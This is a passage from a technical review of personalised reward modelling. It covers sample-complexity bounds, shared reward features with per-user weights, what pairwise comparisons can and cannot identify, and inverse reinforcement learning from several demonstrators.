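Barreto and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They ask how closely the loss on the training data matches the loss over the whole population of users. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, give n comparisons each. For any one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses differ by no more than

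[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

Here the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. When m is large, the bound is close to √(2g(W/mn + B/m)). W is divided by mn, the total number of comparisons, but B is divided only by m, the number of raters.

For example, let W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 1,000 comparisons from ten raters, the bound is 0.27. It stays at 0.27 however many more comparisons those raters make, because ten people may not represent the population. With one comparison from each of 1,000 raters, the bound is 0.02. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when the developer draws a new rater for each one.

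This is consistent with the result that one answer per person reveals nothing about the metric. Barreto and colleagues' bound is about prediction, and one answer from each of 1,000 people can show quite accurately how often a given model predicts the population's choices. Wang and colleagues' theorem is about recovering the metric when each person's ideal point is also unknown. In that case, every metric fits the 1,000 answers equally well, so the answers can't be used to choose between metrics.

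The difference matters once training has to select a model. In Barreto and colleagues' bound for that case, g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models training could select. If a model can make unrestricted predictions for each user, their estimate of this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of users in the population. Each additional user then adds unknowns, as in the ideal point model.

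Barreto and colleagues avoid this growth by making adaptation part of the model. To predict a user's choice, the model first fits the weights to a few of that user's other answers. Training only has to select the shared features. But every rater must supply the answers used for adaptation as well as the comparison that the model predicts, so one comparison per rater is no longer enough.

The same limit applies to ordinary joint training of features and weights. If a rater answers no more questions than there are features, some weights will usually fit all of the answers, so those answers provide little evidence about which features are right. Given both results, it seems sensible to recruit many raters but ask each of them more questions than the model has features.

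Barreto and colleagues' own experiments used far more than one comparison per rater. In their standard set-up, 60 simulated raters supplied about 3,200 judgements each. Predictions for new users improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, but the total number of judgements rose too, because the researchers lengthened training to keep the number per rater about the same. The experiment shows that more raters with more data help, but it does not test how to divide a fixed number of judgements among raters.

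The bound also explains why personal models can need more data when users agree. A personal model can then predict no better than the best common one, but training selects from many more possible models, so the bound generally rises. Personal models also have more unknowns. If 55 users had identical ideal points in ten dimensions, a model with one shared ideal point would have 65 unknowns, while a model with a separate point for each user would have 605. Barreto and colleagues compare upper limits on the error, which makes the need for more data likely but does not prove it.

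### Bounds for shared features

Park and colleagues analyse shared features with a weight vector for each user. Their bounds apply to the final policy: they limit how much reward a user loses because the developer trained on an estimated reward instead of the true one. With k features, N users and n comparisons from each, the loss is at most of order

√(kS/(Nn) + k/n)

if constants and logarithms are left out. S measures the complexity of everything that training has to learn, and the Nn comparisons from all users help to learn it. The term k/n is the cost of fitting one user's k weights, and only that user's n comparisons reduce it.

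If the features are weighted sums of d given numbers, S is about dk + Nk. Without shared features, each user would need a separate weight for each of the d numbers, and S would be about Nd. For ten features, 1,000 users and 4,096 numbers from a language model, S is about 51,000 with shared features and 4.1 million without them.

The bound for a new user is nearly the same as for the users in training, provided the new user gives as many comparisons as each of them did. The theorem does not show that fewer comparisons are enough, which is what developers hope for in practice.

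Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below order √(k/n) for every problem of this kind. For features that are weighted sums, their upper bound is about √k times this lower bound, even with many users. The number of comparisons needed for a given loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of about k, or ten for ten features. Park and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work.

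All these bounds also contain a factor that is large when the comparisons don't cover the kinds of response that the best policy would give. For example, thousands of comparisons between mediocre answers may provide little information about which excellent answer a user would prefer. Most of the bounds also assume that every user's reward lies in the span of the shared features.

Liu and colleagues drop this assumption, but their approach has a larger personal part and an error that more data cannot remove. The table compares the number of unknowns in several designs, assuming 1,000 users. The last two rows describe retraining a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix in a network, the first of them with a rank-8 adapter.

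| Design | Unknowns common to all users | Unknowns for each user | Total unknowns divided by 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal points in 10 dimensions, shared metric | 55 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Ideal points in 10 dimensions, separate metrics | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 shared features computed from 4,096 numbers | 40,960 | 10 | 51 |
| Separate weights on all 4,096 numbers | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Adapter with a shared and a personal factor | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,801 |
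| Separate retraining of the whole table | 0 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |

These figures count unknowns, and developers can train a model with far fewer comparisons than unknowns by using good starting values and penalizing large weights. The counts still show which designs benefit from more users. Doubling the number of users would reduce the figure for shared features from 51 to about 30 but would barely change the figure for the adapter, because almost all of its unknowns are user-specific.

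The theorems of Liu and colleagues and of Park and colleagues both contain square roots, which imply that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss. Reducing the loss to a tenth would then take 100 times as many comparisons. Liu and colleagues summarise both results as growing in proportion to 1/ε, which would mean only ten times as many.

### Measurements with simulated users

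Barreto and colleagues used the simulated users described earlier to measure how quickly the reward-feature model adapts to a new user. They trained a 32-feature version on 60 raters and tested it on 500 held-out users.

| Answers from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further choices predicted correctly | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 79% |

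Most of the improvement came within the first 30 answers, though the figure for 30 answers is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The slow start is partly unavoidable, because no method could identify every user from fewer than 13 answers. There are 8,192 ways to like or dislike the 13 properties in the simulation, and each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Real people would probably need more answers, because the simulated users never contradicted themselves.

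The researchers also gave two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a user's answers and asked them to predict the next choice. Neither did better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since newer models are much more capable and the simulated tastes were peculiar. For instance, a user might care about the proportion of vowels in a response, which is hard to notice by reading a few examples.

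Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with training a separate reward model for each user. A separate model needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to reach its full performance, and PReF matched it with roughly 20, about 25 times fewer. PReF also predicted new users' choices better than a single reward model shared by all users after five answers from each new user.

The factor of 25 covers only the new user's answers, not the judgements used to learn the features. Learning them took roughly 5,400 simulated judgements in the smaller of the two datasets. If each new user then needs about 480 fewer comparisons, sharing features reduces the total after about a dozen new users. A company with many users would reach that number almost at once, but a laboratory with five participants and one robot might not.

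That dataset also suits shared features unusually well because its preferences have few dimensions by design. A language model simulated 84 users, each defined by two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length, formality and humour, and PReF learned eight features. Users with more varied tastes would need more features, so each user would have to give more answers.

Choosing the questions well further reduces the number of comparisons, by a factor of about 2.7 in the test described earlier. This gain is much smaller than the one from sharing features, but it requires no extra work from the user.

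Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with Poddar and colleagues' user codes and with PAL, after 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user. Their paper labels the scores as win rates in one place and as a measure of prediction accuracy in another, so the values are hard to interpret, but the pattern is clearer. PReF and the user codes were level after five answers, but PReF kept improving and was clearly ahead after 20, while the user codes gained nothing between 10 and 20. PAL was far behind throughout. A plausible reason PReF pulled ahead of the user codes is that it refits the weights to all the answers each time, whereas the user codes depend on an encoder that may not have learned to use a longer list of answers.

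### When separate models catch up

The designers of a simulation decide how much its users have in common. Canal and colleagues also tested their model on data from 48 real people. Each person had compared every pair of 37 colours in both orders, answering 1,332 questions, so the researchers could vary how many of the answers the model received.

Three numbers described each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The designers of this colour space intended equal distances to look like equal differences. Even so, a model that used ordinary distance and learned only the ideal points predicted choices markedly worse than one that also learned the metric. The learned metric depended mostly on lightness, so lightness influenced people's preferences more than hue did, even though they may see differences in both equally clearly.

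With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, a metric shared by everyone predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With many pairs, the separate metrics did better.

The crossover came so early because sharing the metric saves only about six unknowns per person, and 20 choices are enough to make up for that. With three features, one person's metric and ideal point have nine unknowns, compared with an average of 3.1 per person when 48 people share the metric.

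The crossover also suggests that these people did not all have the same metric. If they had, the shared model would have predicted at least as well with any amount of data, because fitting separate metrics would only have added noise. The shared metric was an approximation that improved predictions when there were few answers but limited their accuracy once there were many.

With more features, the crossover should come much later. A separate metric and ideal point for each user have 65 unknowns with ten features and about 8.4 million with 4,096. No user would answer millions of comparisons.

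## What comparisons can and cannot determine about features and weights

More comparisons make an estimate more accurate, but some parts of a reward model would stay unknown even if every user answered every possible question many times. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. In a model with shared features, each user's reward is identifiable apart from its zero point and, in some cases, its scale, but the separate features and weights are not.

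### One user's reward

Comparisons can't detect a constant added to all of a user's rewards. With language models they determine even less, because users normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change which response the model predicts a user will prefer. Ben's reward could be 100 higher for every answer to a cooking question, so we can't tell from his rewards whether he liked a recipe more than some legal advice.

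*ResponseRank* (2025) makes a related point about separate kinds of text. If Ben compares poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, his answers don't place the two on a common scale. But shared weights can connect them, and *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) shows that a model with known features can be identifiable even when the comparisons fall into unconnected groups. If Ben weights brevity and formality the same way in poems and recipes, both kinds of comparison help determine those two weights. The pairs must still differ in enough directions, because pairs that differ only in brevity don't help determine the weight on formality.

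The scale of a reward depends on an assumption about noise. Ana chooses A over B 65% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.6 if her reliability β is 1. A gap of 0.3 with a β of 2 predicts the same 65%, so her choices determine only the product of the gap and β.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this assumption contributes when people compare sequences of steps, each with its own reward. If β is known and people can compare sequences of any length, including an empty one, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the same people never made a mistake, their choices would reveal only the order of the sequences, which doubling every reward would not change. Mistakes are informative because someone who picks the worse option 35% of the time must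 find it only slightly worse. But this works only if mistakes follow the assumed formula. Tiredness also makes choices less consistent, and the model would treat that inconsistency as a weaker preference.

Some models learn the amount of noise too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response an average reward r and a spread s, which represents disagreement between annotators. The probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

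Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and s by the same positive number changes nothing, so the comparisons don't determine the scale.

Fang and colleagues restore the zero and the scale with two anchors, labels that record whether a response passes a lower and a higher threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time. The thresholds then lie one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average r and the standard deviation s are both 0.5. The anchors require judgements of single responses, which few preference datasets contain. Fang and colleagues generated these judgements with other reward models and language-model judges, so the zero and the scale reflect the standards of those models.

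### Rewriting the shared features

Shared features have a much larger ambiguity, which both Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues describe. Take any invertible k × k matrix R, meaning a linear change that another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace the features φ(x) by Rφ(x) and each user's weights w by (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The new reward is

((R⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Rφ(x)) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ(x) = w·φ(x)

which is the old reward. No comparison by any user can distinguish the two versions.

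For Ana and Ben, the developer could replace brevity and formality by their sum and their difference.

| | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Features | brevity, formality | brevity + formality, brevity − formality |
| Response A | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.7) |
| Response B | (0.3, 0.8) | (1.1, −0.5) |
| Ana's weights | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Ben's weights | (−1, 2) | (0.5, −1.5) |
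| Ana's reward for A | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 1.65 + 0.35 = 2.0 |
| Ana's reward for B | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.65 − 0.25 = 1.4 |
| Ben's reward for A | −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5 | 0.55 − 1.05 = −0.5 |
| Ben's reward for B | −0.3 + 1.6 = 1.3 | 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.3 |

In the original version, Ana and Ben both like formality and disagree about brevity. In the rewritten version, both like answers that are brief and formal but disagree about whether brevity should outweigh formality. Both descriptions are correct. With varied enough users and comparisons, the data determine the span and each user's reward, but both pairs of features fit the data equally well.

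The developer could even choose R so that one feature is Ana's complete reward and the other is Ben's. With two users and two features, the developer therefore can't tell from the data whether the features are shared. Only choices from more users could help test this.

The similarity between users' weight vectors also depends on which version of the features and weights is used. The vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles, which suggests that Ana and Ben have nothing in common. If the developer doubles the brevity feature and halves its weights, the vectors become (1, 1) and (−0.5, 2), and the angle shrinks to 59 degrees. Grouping users by these angles can therefore produce arbitrary groups. Comparing users' predicted choices on a common set of responses avoids the problem. For the same reason, Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities that don't depend on the choice of R, such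 as the population direction, and don't interpret individual features.

### What narrows the choice

More data about rewards can't single out one version of the features and weights, because every version gives the same rewards. Even absolute ratings with anchors, which can fix the zero and scale of Ben's reward, can't show whether it is made of brevity and formality or of the sum and difference of the two. To identify one version, the developer has to restrict the weights or collect information about the features.

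PReF's penalty on large weights is too weak to single out one version of the features and weights, because it is the same for versions that differ by a rotation or reflection. For example, if the developer divides the rewritten features by √2 and multiplies the weights by √2, Ana's weights become (2.12, 0.71). Their squared length is 5, the same as for (2, 1), and the squared length of Ben's weights is also unchanged.

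LoRe's non-negative weights, which must sum to one, rule out many more versions. Eldagla and colleagues describe identifiability as the price of dropping this constraint, but the constraint doesn't fully secure it. Suppose again that the features are Ana's and Ben's complete rewards. The developer could replace them by

- 1.5 × Ana's reward − 0.5 × Ben's reward
- 1.5 × Ben's reward − 0.5 × Ana's reward

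and give Ana weights of (0.75, 0.25) and Ben (0.25, 0.75). These weights also satisfy the constraint. In the earlier picture of a triangle that must contain every user, a larger triangle always works too. Choosing the smallest one would make the features depend on the most extreme people in the training data.

Another restriction is sparsity, the assumption that each user cares about only a few features. Someone who cares only about brevity has weights of (1, 0) in the original version and (0.5, 0.5) in the rewritten one, so a penalty on the number of nonzero weights favours the original. With enough users who each care about only a few features, sparsity can determine the features up to their order, sign and scale. If most people care a little about many things, the penalty will still select some features, but they may not match what anyone cares about.

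When Eldagla and colleagues need interpretable axes, they find the main directions in which users' rewards differ and apply a varimax rotation, a standard method that makes the numbers on each axis either large or close to zero. This determines the axes for one group of users, but another group could give different axes.

Hand-written features remove the ambiguity. If the developer defines the features as brevity and formality, only one weight vector reproduces Ana's choice probabilities, provided that the pairs vary in both. But the model misses whatever the developer left out, such as Ben's wish for sources. Asking users about single features, as in the mushroom study, also limits the model to features that people can name.

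Even known features are hard to separate when they usually occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with scores for truthfulness and instruction following from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. They generated choices from a reward that gave instruction following three times the weight of truthfulness, then trained reward models on those choices with only the text as input, not the scores. The table shows how many new choices the models predicted correctly.

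| Correlation between the two scores in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| New pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on pairs like those in training would hardly notice the problem. Unlimited data would solve it here because the two scores were never perfectly correlated, but their correlation in the full dataset is already 0.63.

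### Why users should judge the same pairs

If Ana and Ben never judge the same pair, their answers may differ because of the pairs rather than their tastes. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem by having all their artificial users judge one pool of responses. If each user had instead judged responses written for that user, a single reward that detected whether a response suited its intended reader could have predicted everyone's choices.

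The data also have to record who gave each answer. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations between rewards produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. Anonymous comparisons therefore can't show whether the people who like one response also tend to like another.

Asking several users about the same pairs leaves fewer answers for new pairs and does not help select R, but it makes the users' rewards comparable, whichever features the developer uses to express them.

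### Experts whose answers may be reversed

With a single shared feature, R is just a number. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study a model of this kind, in which several experts judge the same task. It learns one reward r and a trust value αᵤ for each expert:

P(expert u prefers A to B) = σ(αᵤ(r(A) − r(B)))

An expert with positive trust tends to choose the better option, and one with zero trust answers at random. An expert with negative trust tends to choose the worse option, so the model learns from the reverse of their answers. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the scale, but reversing the signs of r and every αᵤ together still changes no prediction. Hosseini and colleagues prove that only this sign and a constant added to r remain undetermined if the comparisons connect all the behaviours and enough comparisons overlap to connect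 all the experts.

Because the data can't determine the sign of the reward, the method relies on the majority. It starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first training step follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, the learned reward always had the correct sign. It never did with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. When the initial reward was large and random instead of zero, the learned reward had the correct sign in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority.

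The sign matters because Hosseini and colleagues train one policy on r alone. It wouldn't matter for personal rewards, since αᵤr stays the same when both αᵤ and r change sign. Their model also can't distinguish a saboteur from someone with the opposite taste. If it learned to reward short answers, it would give Ben, who dislikes them, negative trust and treat his preference as an error to reverse.

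### Answers of "incomparable"

Letting people give answers other than a plain choice can provide some information that the choice alone does not. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert choose between two behaviours, call them equal, or call them incomparable. The expert judges each behaviour on several objectives, such as speed and safety. Let δ be the vector of how far the first behaviour is ahead of the second on each objective. In their model, the sum of δ's entries determines which behaviour the expert favours, and the expert is more likely to answer "incomparable" as the entries spread further apart.

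Suppose there are two objectives and δ = (3, 0). The only other list with the same sum and spread is (0, 3), which swaps the names of the objectives. With three objectives, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread. The expert's answers fit both lists, even though the first behaviour is never worse under (3, 0, 0) but is worse on one objective under (−1, 2, 2). Infinitely many other lists also fit.

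Drago and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole model, assuming that the objectives are weighted sums of known features and the comparisons are varied enough. If there are two objectives, the data determine them up to relabelling. If there are three or more, infinitely many rotations of them fit the data equally well. In both cases, the strength of the conflict is also uncertain. For example, with two objectives, the data cannot distinguish (3, 0) from (2.25, 0.75) with an expert who is twice as sensitive to conflict.

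The best policy for the sum of the objectives is the same in every version. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the developer doesn't underestimate the expert's sensitivity to conflict. With three or more objectives, the exact guarantee holds only for weightings that are close to equal.

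### Features that belong to one user

When a feature belongs to Ben alone, his comparisons determine only the product vψ(x), and nobody else's choices help to separate the feature from its weight. If he has several personal features, a single feature equal to their weighted sum would fit his choices just as well. His choices therefore can't determine how many personal features he has, and one learned feature can merge several concerns, as happened in the driving study.

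A freely learned personal feature also makes the shared weights ambiguous. Ben's weights are −1 on brevity, 2 on formality and 3 on sources. Suppose a network learns "sources + brevity" as his personal feature. His reward is then

−4 × brevity + 2 × formality + 3 × (sources + brevity)

which is the same as before, although his weight on brevity has gone from −1 to −4. The developer can prevent this by writing the feature in words or by requiring it to be uncorrelated with the shared ones. The second solution has a cost: if answers with sources tend to be longer, part of Ben's liking for sources will appear as a dislike of brevity.

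Users' weights are hard to compare because their personal features can have different scales. Ana's feature might run from 0 to 1 with a weight of 4, and Ben's from 0 to 100 with a weight of 0.1. Her weight is larger, but his feature can change his reward by 10 and hers only by 4. Comparing these reward ranges removes the arbitrary units, but Ben's larger range could mean that he cares more or that he answers more consistently, and choices alone can't show which. Anchoring both scales to a label such as "acceptable" would help only if the label meant the same thing to both users.

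### Who asks and what they ask

Chatbot users usually judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Suppose Ana asks only about programming and chooses brief answers, while Ben asks only for help with letters and chooses long ones. They may have different tastes in length, or everyone may want brief answers about code and long letters. Both explanations fit the data, but if Ana needs a letter, she will want a brief one under the first explanation and a long one under the second.

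Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding, because a user trait influences both what the user judges and what they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask specialised questions and receive answers full of jargon, which they also like more than other people do. Separating the two influences without further assumptions requires overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some chance of judging every combination of features.

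They tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. They used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations and varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective. When the two always matched in training, all three models predicted fewer than 55% of choices correctly on mismatched prompts, though they did well on matched ones. Accuracy on mismatched prompts rose as the training data included more of them.

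When there was some overlap, a model with shared features and a separate head for each objective was more accurate than a network that received the objective as an extra input. Training the features to contain no information about the rater's objective improved accuracy further. These models were given each rater's objective, whereas a developer would normally have to infer it.

The most direct remedy is to assign prompts to people at random, including prompts that others wrote. Ana would then judge some letters, although she might judge them less carefully than she judges answers she needs.

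### Which ambiguities change behaviour

An ambiguity in the reward is harmless if every version that fits the comparisons leads to the same behaviour, so whether it matters depends on how the developer uses the reward.

| What the comparisons leave open | Effect on choosing the best of n responses | Where else it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, or any function of the prompt | none | tasks whose length can vary |
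| The scale of a user's reward | none | training with a penalty for leaving the starting model, or adding up several users' rewards |
| The choice of features, R | none | adapting to a new user with a penalty, or adjusting one weight by hand |
| The sign of a shared reward | none if each user's own reward is used | training one policy on the shared reward |
| Which of two features matters, if they always occur together | wrong choices when they come apart | the same |
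| Whether a preference belongs to the user or the prompt | wrong choices when the user asks something new | the same |

The reward's scale affects training because the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a fixed strength. If that model is equally likely to give A or B and the penalty strength T is 1, training on Ben's reward makes it give B 86% of the time. Doubling his reward raises this to 97%.

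Adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step is worth +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between sequences of equal length can't reveal this change. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every task a fixed length.

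Even perfectly consistent choices between outcomes can also be insufficient to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of a loss, worth −10, and a win. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. Someone who always picks the better outcome would make the same choices in both cases, ranking the win above safety and safety above the loss.

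Knox and colleagues propose a different model of choice, in which people favour the sequence that departs less from the best possible behaviour. They prove that under this model, unlimited comparisons would determine the optimal policies, even without noise. But people would have to recognise the best behaviour.

The choice of features starts to matter when a new user has made only a few comparisons. If training happens to double the brevity feature, Ben needs a weight of −0.5 on it instead of −1, and a penalty on squared weights is only a quarter as large, so the model learns his dislike of short answers from less evidence. The choice also matters if Ben can adjust the weights himself, because raising the first weight favours shorter answers with the original features, but favours both shorter and more formal answers with the rewritten ones.

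## Inverse reinforcement learning from several people's demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to separate what a person values now from what they are working towards, but one person's behaviour often fits both explanations. For example, a driver who brakes early may dislike speed, or may want to be in the exit lane half a minute later. Demonstrations from several people can resolve this ambiguity if everyone has the same reward. But people may weigh the same features differently, or care about different features.

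### Matching feature totals

IRL describes behaviour using states, such as a car's lane and speed at one moment, and a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away has 0.81 times the weight of an immediate one.

A feature's total is its discounted sum over a demonstration. Suppose a driver spends three steps in the left, left and right lanes, and drives fast in the last two. With γ = 0.9, the total for "left lane" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the total for "fast" is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the reward is linear with weights (2, 1), the drive earns 2 × 1.9 + 1.71 = 5.51. Any policy whose average totals match the driver's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An algorithm can therefore do as well as the driver by matching these totals, without knowing the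 driver's weights. Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment relies on this principle.

Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates the weights by starting with a guess, computing the best policy for it, and comparing that policy's totals with the driver's. If the driver uses the left lane more than the policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on that lane. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

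Many rewards pass this test. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, including the driver's. A reward of 1 for whatever the driver does in each state and 0 for everything else also fits, but it only describes the driver's behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice by taking the most spread-out distribution over possible trajectories whose expected feature totals match the driver's. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(w·Φ), where Φ lists its feature totals. Under this model, a zero reward makes all trajectories equally likely, so it no longer fits a driver who favours some of them.

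### What one person's behaviour leaves open

Assuming noisy choices rules out the zero reward but leaves a large ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it exactly for a person who plans ahead and usually, but not always, takes the better action. With the noise level set to 1, every reward that fits the person's policy has the form

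r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the possible next states)

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the person takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the long-run value of state s. For any choice of v, the formula gives a reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so even unlimited demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined.

For example, suppose Ben works in a library or a café, and every evening he books a seat for the next day. His discount factor γ is 0.5, and he books the library 73% of the time, wherever he is. He may enjoy days in the library more, by an amount d, or he may find the library easier to book, by c. In this model, the log odds of his booking the library are c + γd. Odds of 73 to 27 have a natural logarithm of about 1, so every pair with c + 0.5d = 1 fits.

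| Extra reward for a day in the library (d) | Extra reward for booking it (c) | Chance of booking the library, γ = 0.5 | Same reward, γ = 0 | Same reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 86% |
| 4 | −1 | 73% | 27% | 93% |

The three rewards give the same predictions for Ben but different ones for anyone more or less patient than he is. Their predictions for Ben would also differ if his circumstances changed, for instance if the café began turning away half the people who had booked.

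### When everyone shares one reward

Ana chooses between the same two places with a discount factor of 0, so only the booking itself matters to her. If she has the same reward function as Ben and books the library half the time, c must be 0, and Ben's 73% then implies that d is 2. Together, their choices determine the reward function except for a constant added to every reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if two people share a reward and their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. Demonstrations from a thousand people with Ben's patience and surroundings would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 73% more precise.

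Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this requirement into a test that a computer can run. Because both people have the same reward, the analyst can set their two versions of the formula equal, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. With n states, the unknowns are 2n long-run values, n for each person. The constant always stays free, so the data determine everything else exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent:

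rank of [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)], stacked over all actions a, = 2n − 1

I is the identity matrix, and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the probabilities of moving between states when the first and second person, respectively, take action a. Ana and Ben have two states and two actions, which gives four equations. Three of these are independent, as the test requires.

If two people act in the same environment and differ only in patience, the actions must differ in where they lead in n − 1 independent ways, where n is the number of places. With two places, one difference is enough, such as the difference between booking the library and booking the café.

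Rolland and colleagues ran the full test on 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. A grid of 100 squares, in which one demonstrator's moves missed their intended square more often than the other's, also passed. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities in T₁ and T₂, and small errors can change the rank, so the paper also gives a stricter version of the test for estimated values.

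An environment fails the test, however many people demonstrate, if part of its state changes regardless of anyone's actions, as the weather does. A bonus for sunny days would change nobody's decisions, so no behaviour can reveal it. The inferred reward may still be good enough to predict behaviour elsewhere. In a grid with random wind, demonstrations from four demonstrators who had experienced different winds were enough to compute the best policy for a new wind pattern, although their reward remained partly undetermined.

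Known features can remove even this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. The model has 400 states, so the test requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. They then assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three features: output, remaining capital and investment. With one unknown weight per feature, the rank rose to 803 (2 × 400 + 3). Two firms' behaviour then determined all three weights exactly. The reward could not even be shifted by a constant, because no weighting of these features gives the same reward everywhere.

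The same restriction would help with Ben. If the analyst knew that he cared only about where he spent the day, c would be 0 and the analyst could work out from Ben's bookings alone that d is 2. But if the analyst assumed this and Ben actually preferred the library because it is easier to book, the estimate of d would be precise but wrong.

### Unknown planning horizons

These results assume that the analyst knows how heavily each person discounts future rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, doctors taking patients off ventilators may share a goal but give different priority to immediate changes in a patient's condition.

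Wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward. Suppose the analyst correctly assumes 0.5 for Ben but assumes 0.2 for Ana instead of 0. The equations become c + 0.2d = 0 and c + 0.5d = 1, so d is 3.33 and c is −0.67. The true reward, with d = 2 and c = 0, no longer satisfies the first equation. The inferred reward reproduces both people's choices perfectly, but it overstates how much they enjoy the library and wrongly implies that they dislike booking it.

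Yao and colleagues found the same problem in a small simulated environment with two demonstrators. For every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward fitted the demonstrations perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. They also tested three demonstrators in this environment and two others, searching discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true discount factors fitted.

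A third person does not always help this much. If Cleo shares Ana and Ben's reward and has a discount factor of 0.25, she books the library 62% of the time. Her choices rule out most combinations of discount factors, but any three equally spaced values still fit, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The number of demonstrators needed therefore depends on the environment.

Yao and colleagues also propose two algorithms that try different discount factors and solve for the reward each time. In the small environment, one algorithm estimated the three discount factors as roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates were inexact but ranked the demonstrators correctly by patience. All the demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed model of choice. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this model, and a person who is merely inconsistent could look like one with a different horizon.

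### The same features with different weights

Ana and Ben may both consider how pleasant a place is and how easy it is to book, but weigh these differently. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) assume that each demonstration has its own reward, drawn from a distribution that describes the population, and they estimate this distribution from all the demonstrations together. This is a compromise between fitting one reward to everyone and fitting each person's reward separately. If most drivers strongly dislike collisions, the reward estimated for a new driver will also strongly penalize them, even if that driver's only demonstration is a short drive that never came near another car.

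The rewards in this model assign a value to each state instead of weighting features, but the same approach works for weights. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per reward, its policies improved as the number of demonstrations grew. A model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse, because each new demonstration came from a different reward.

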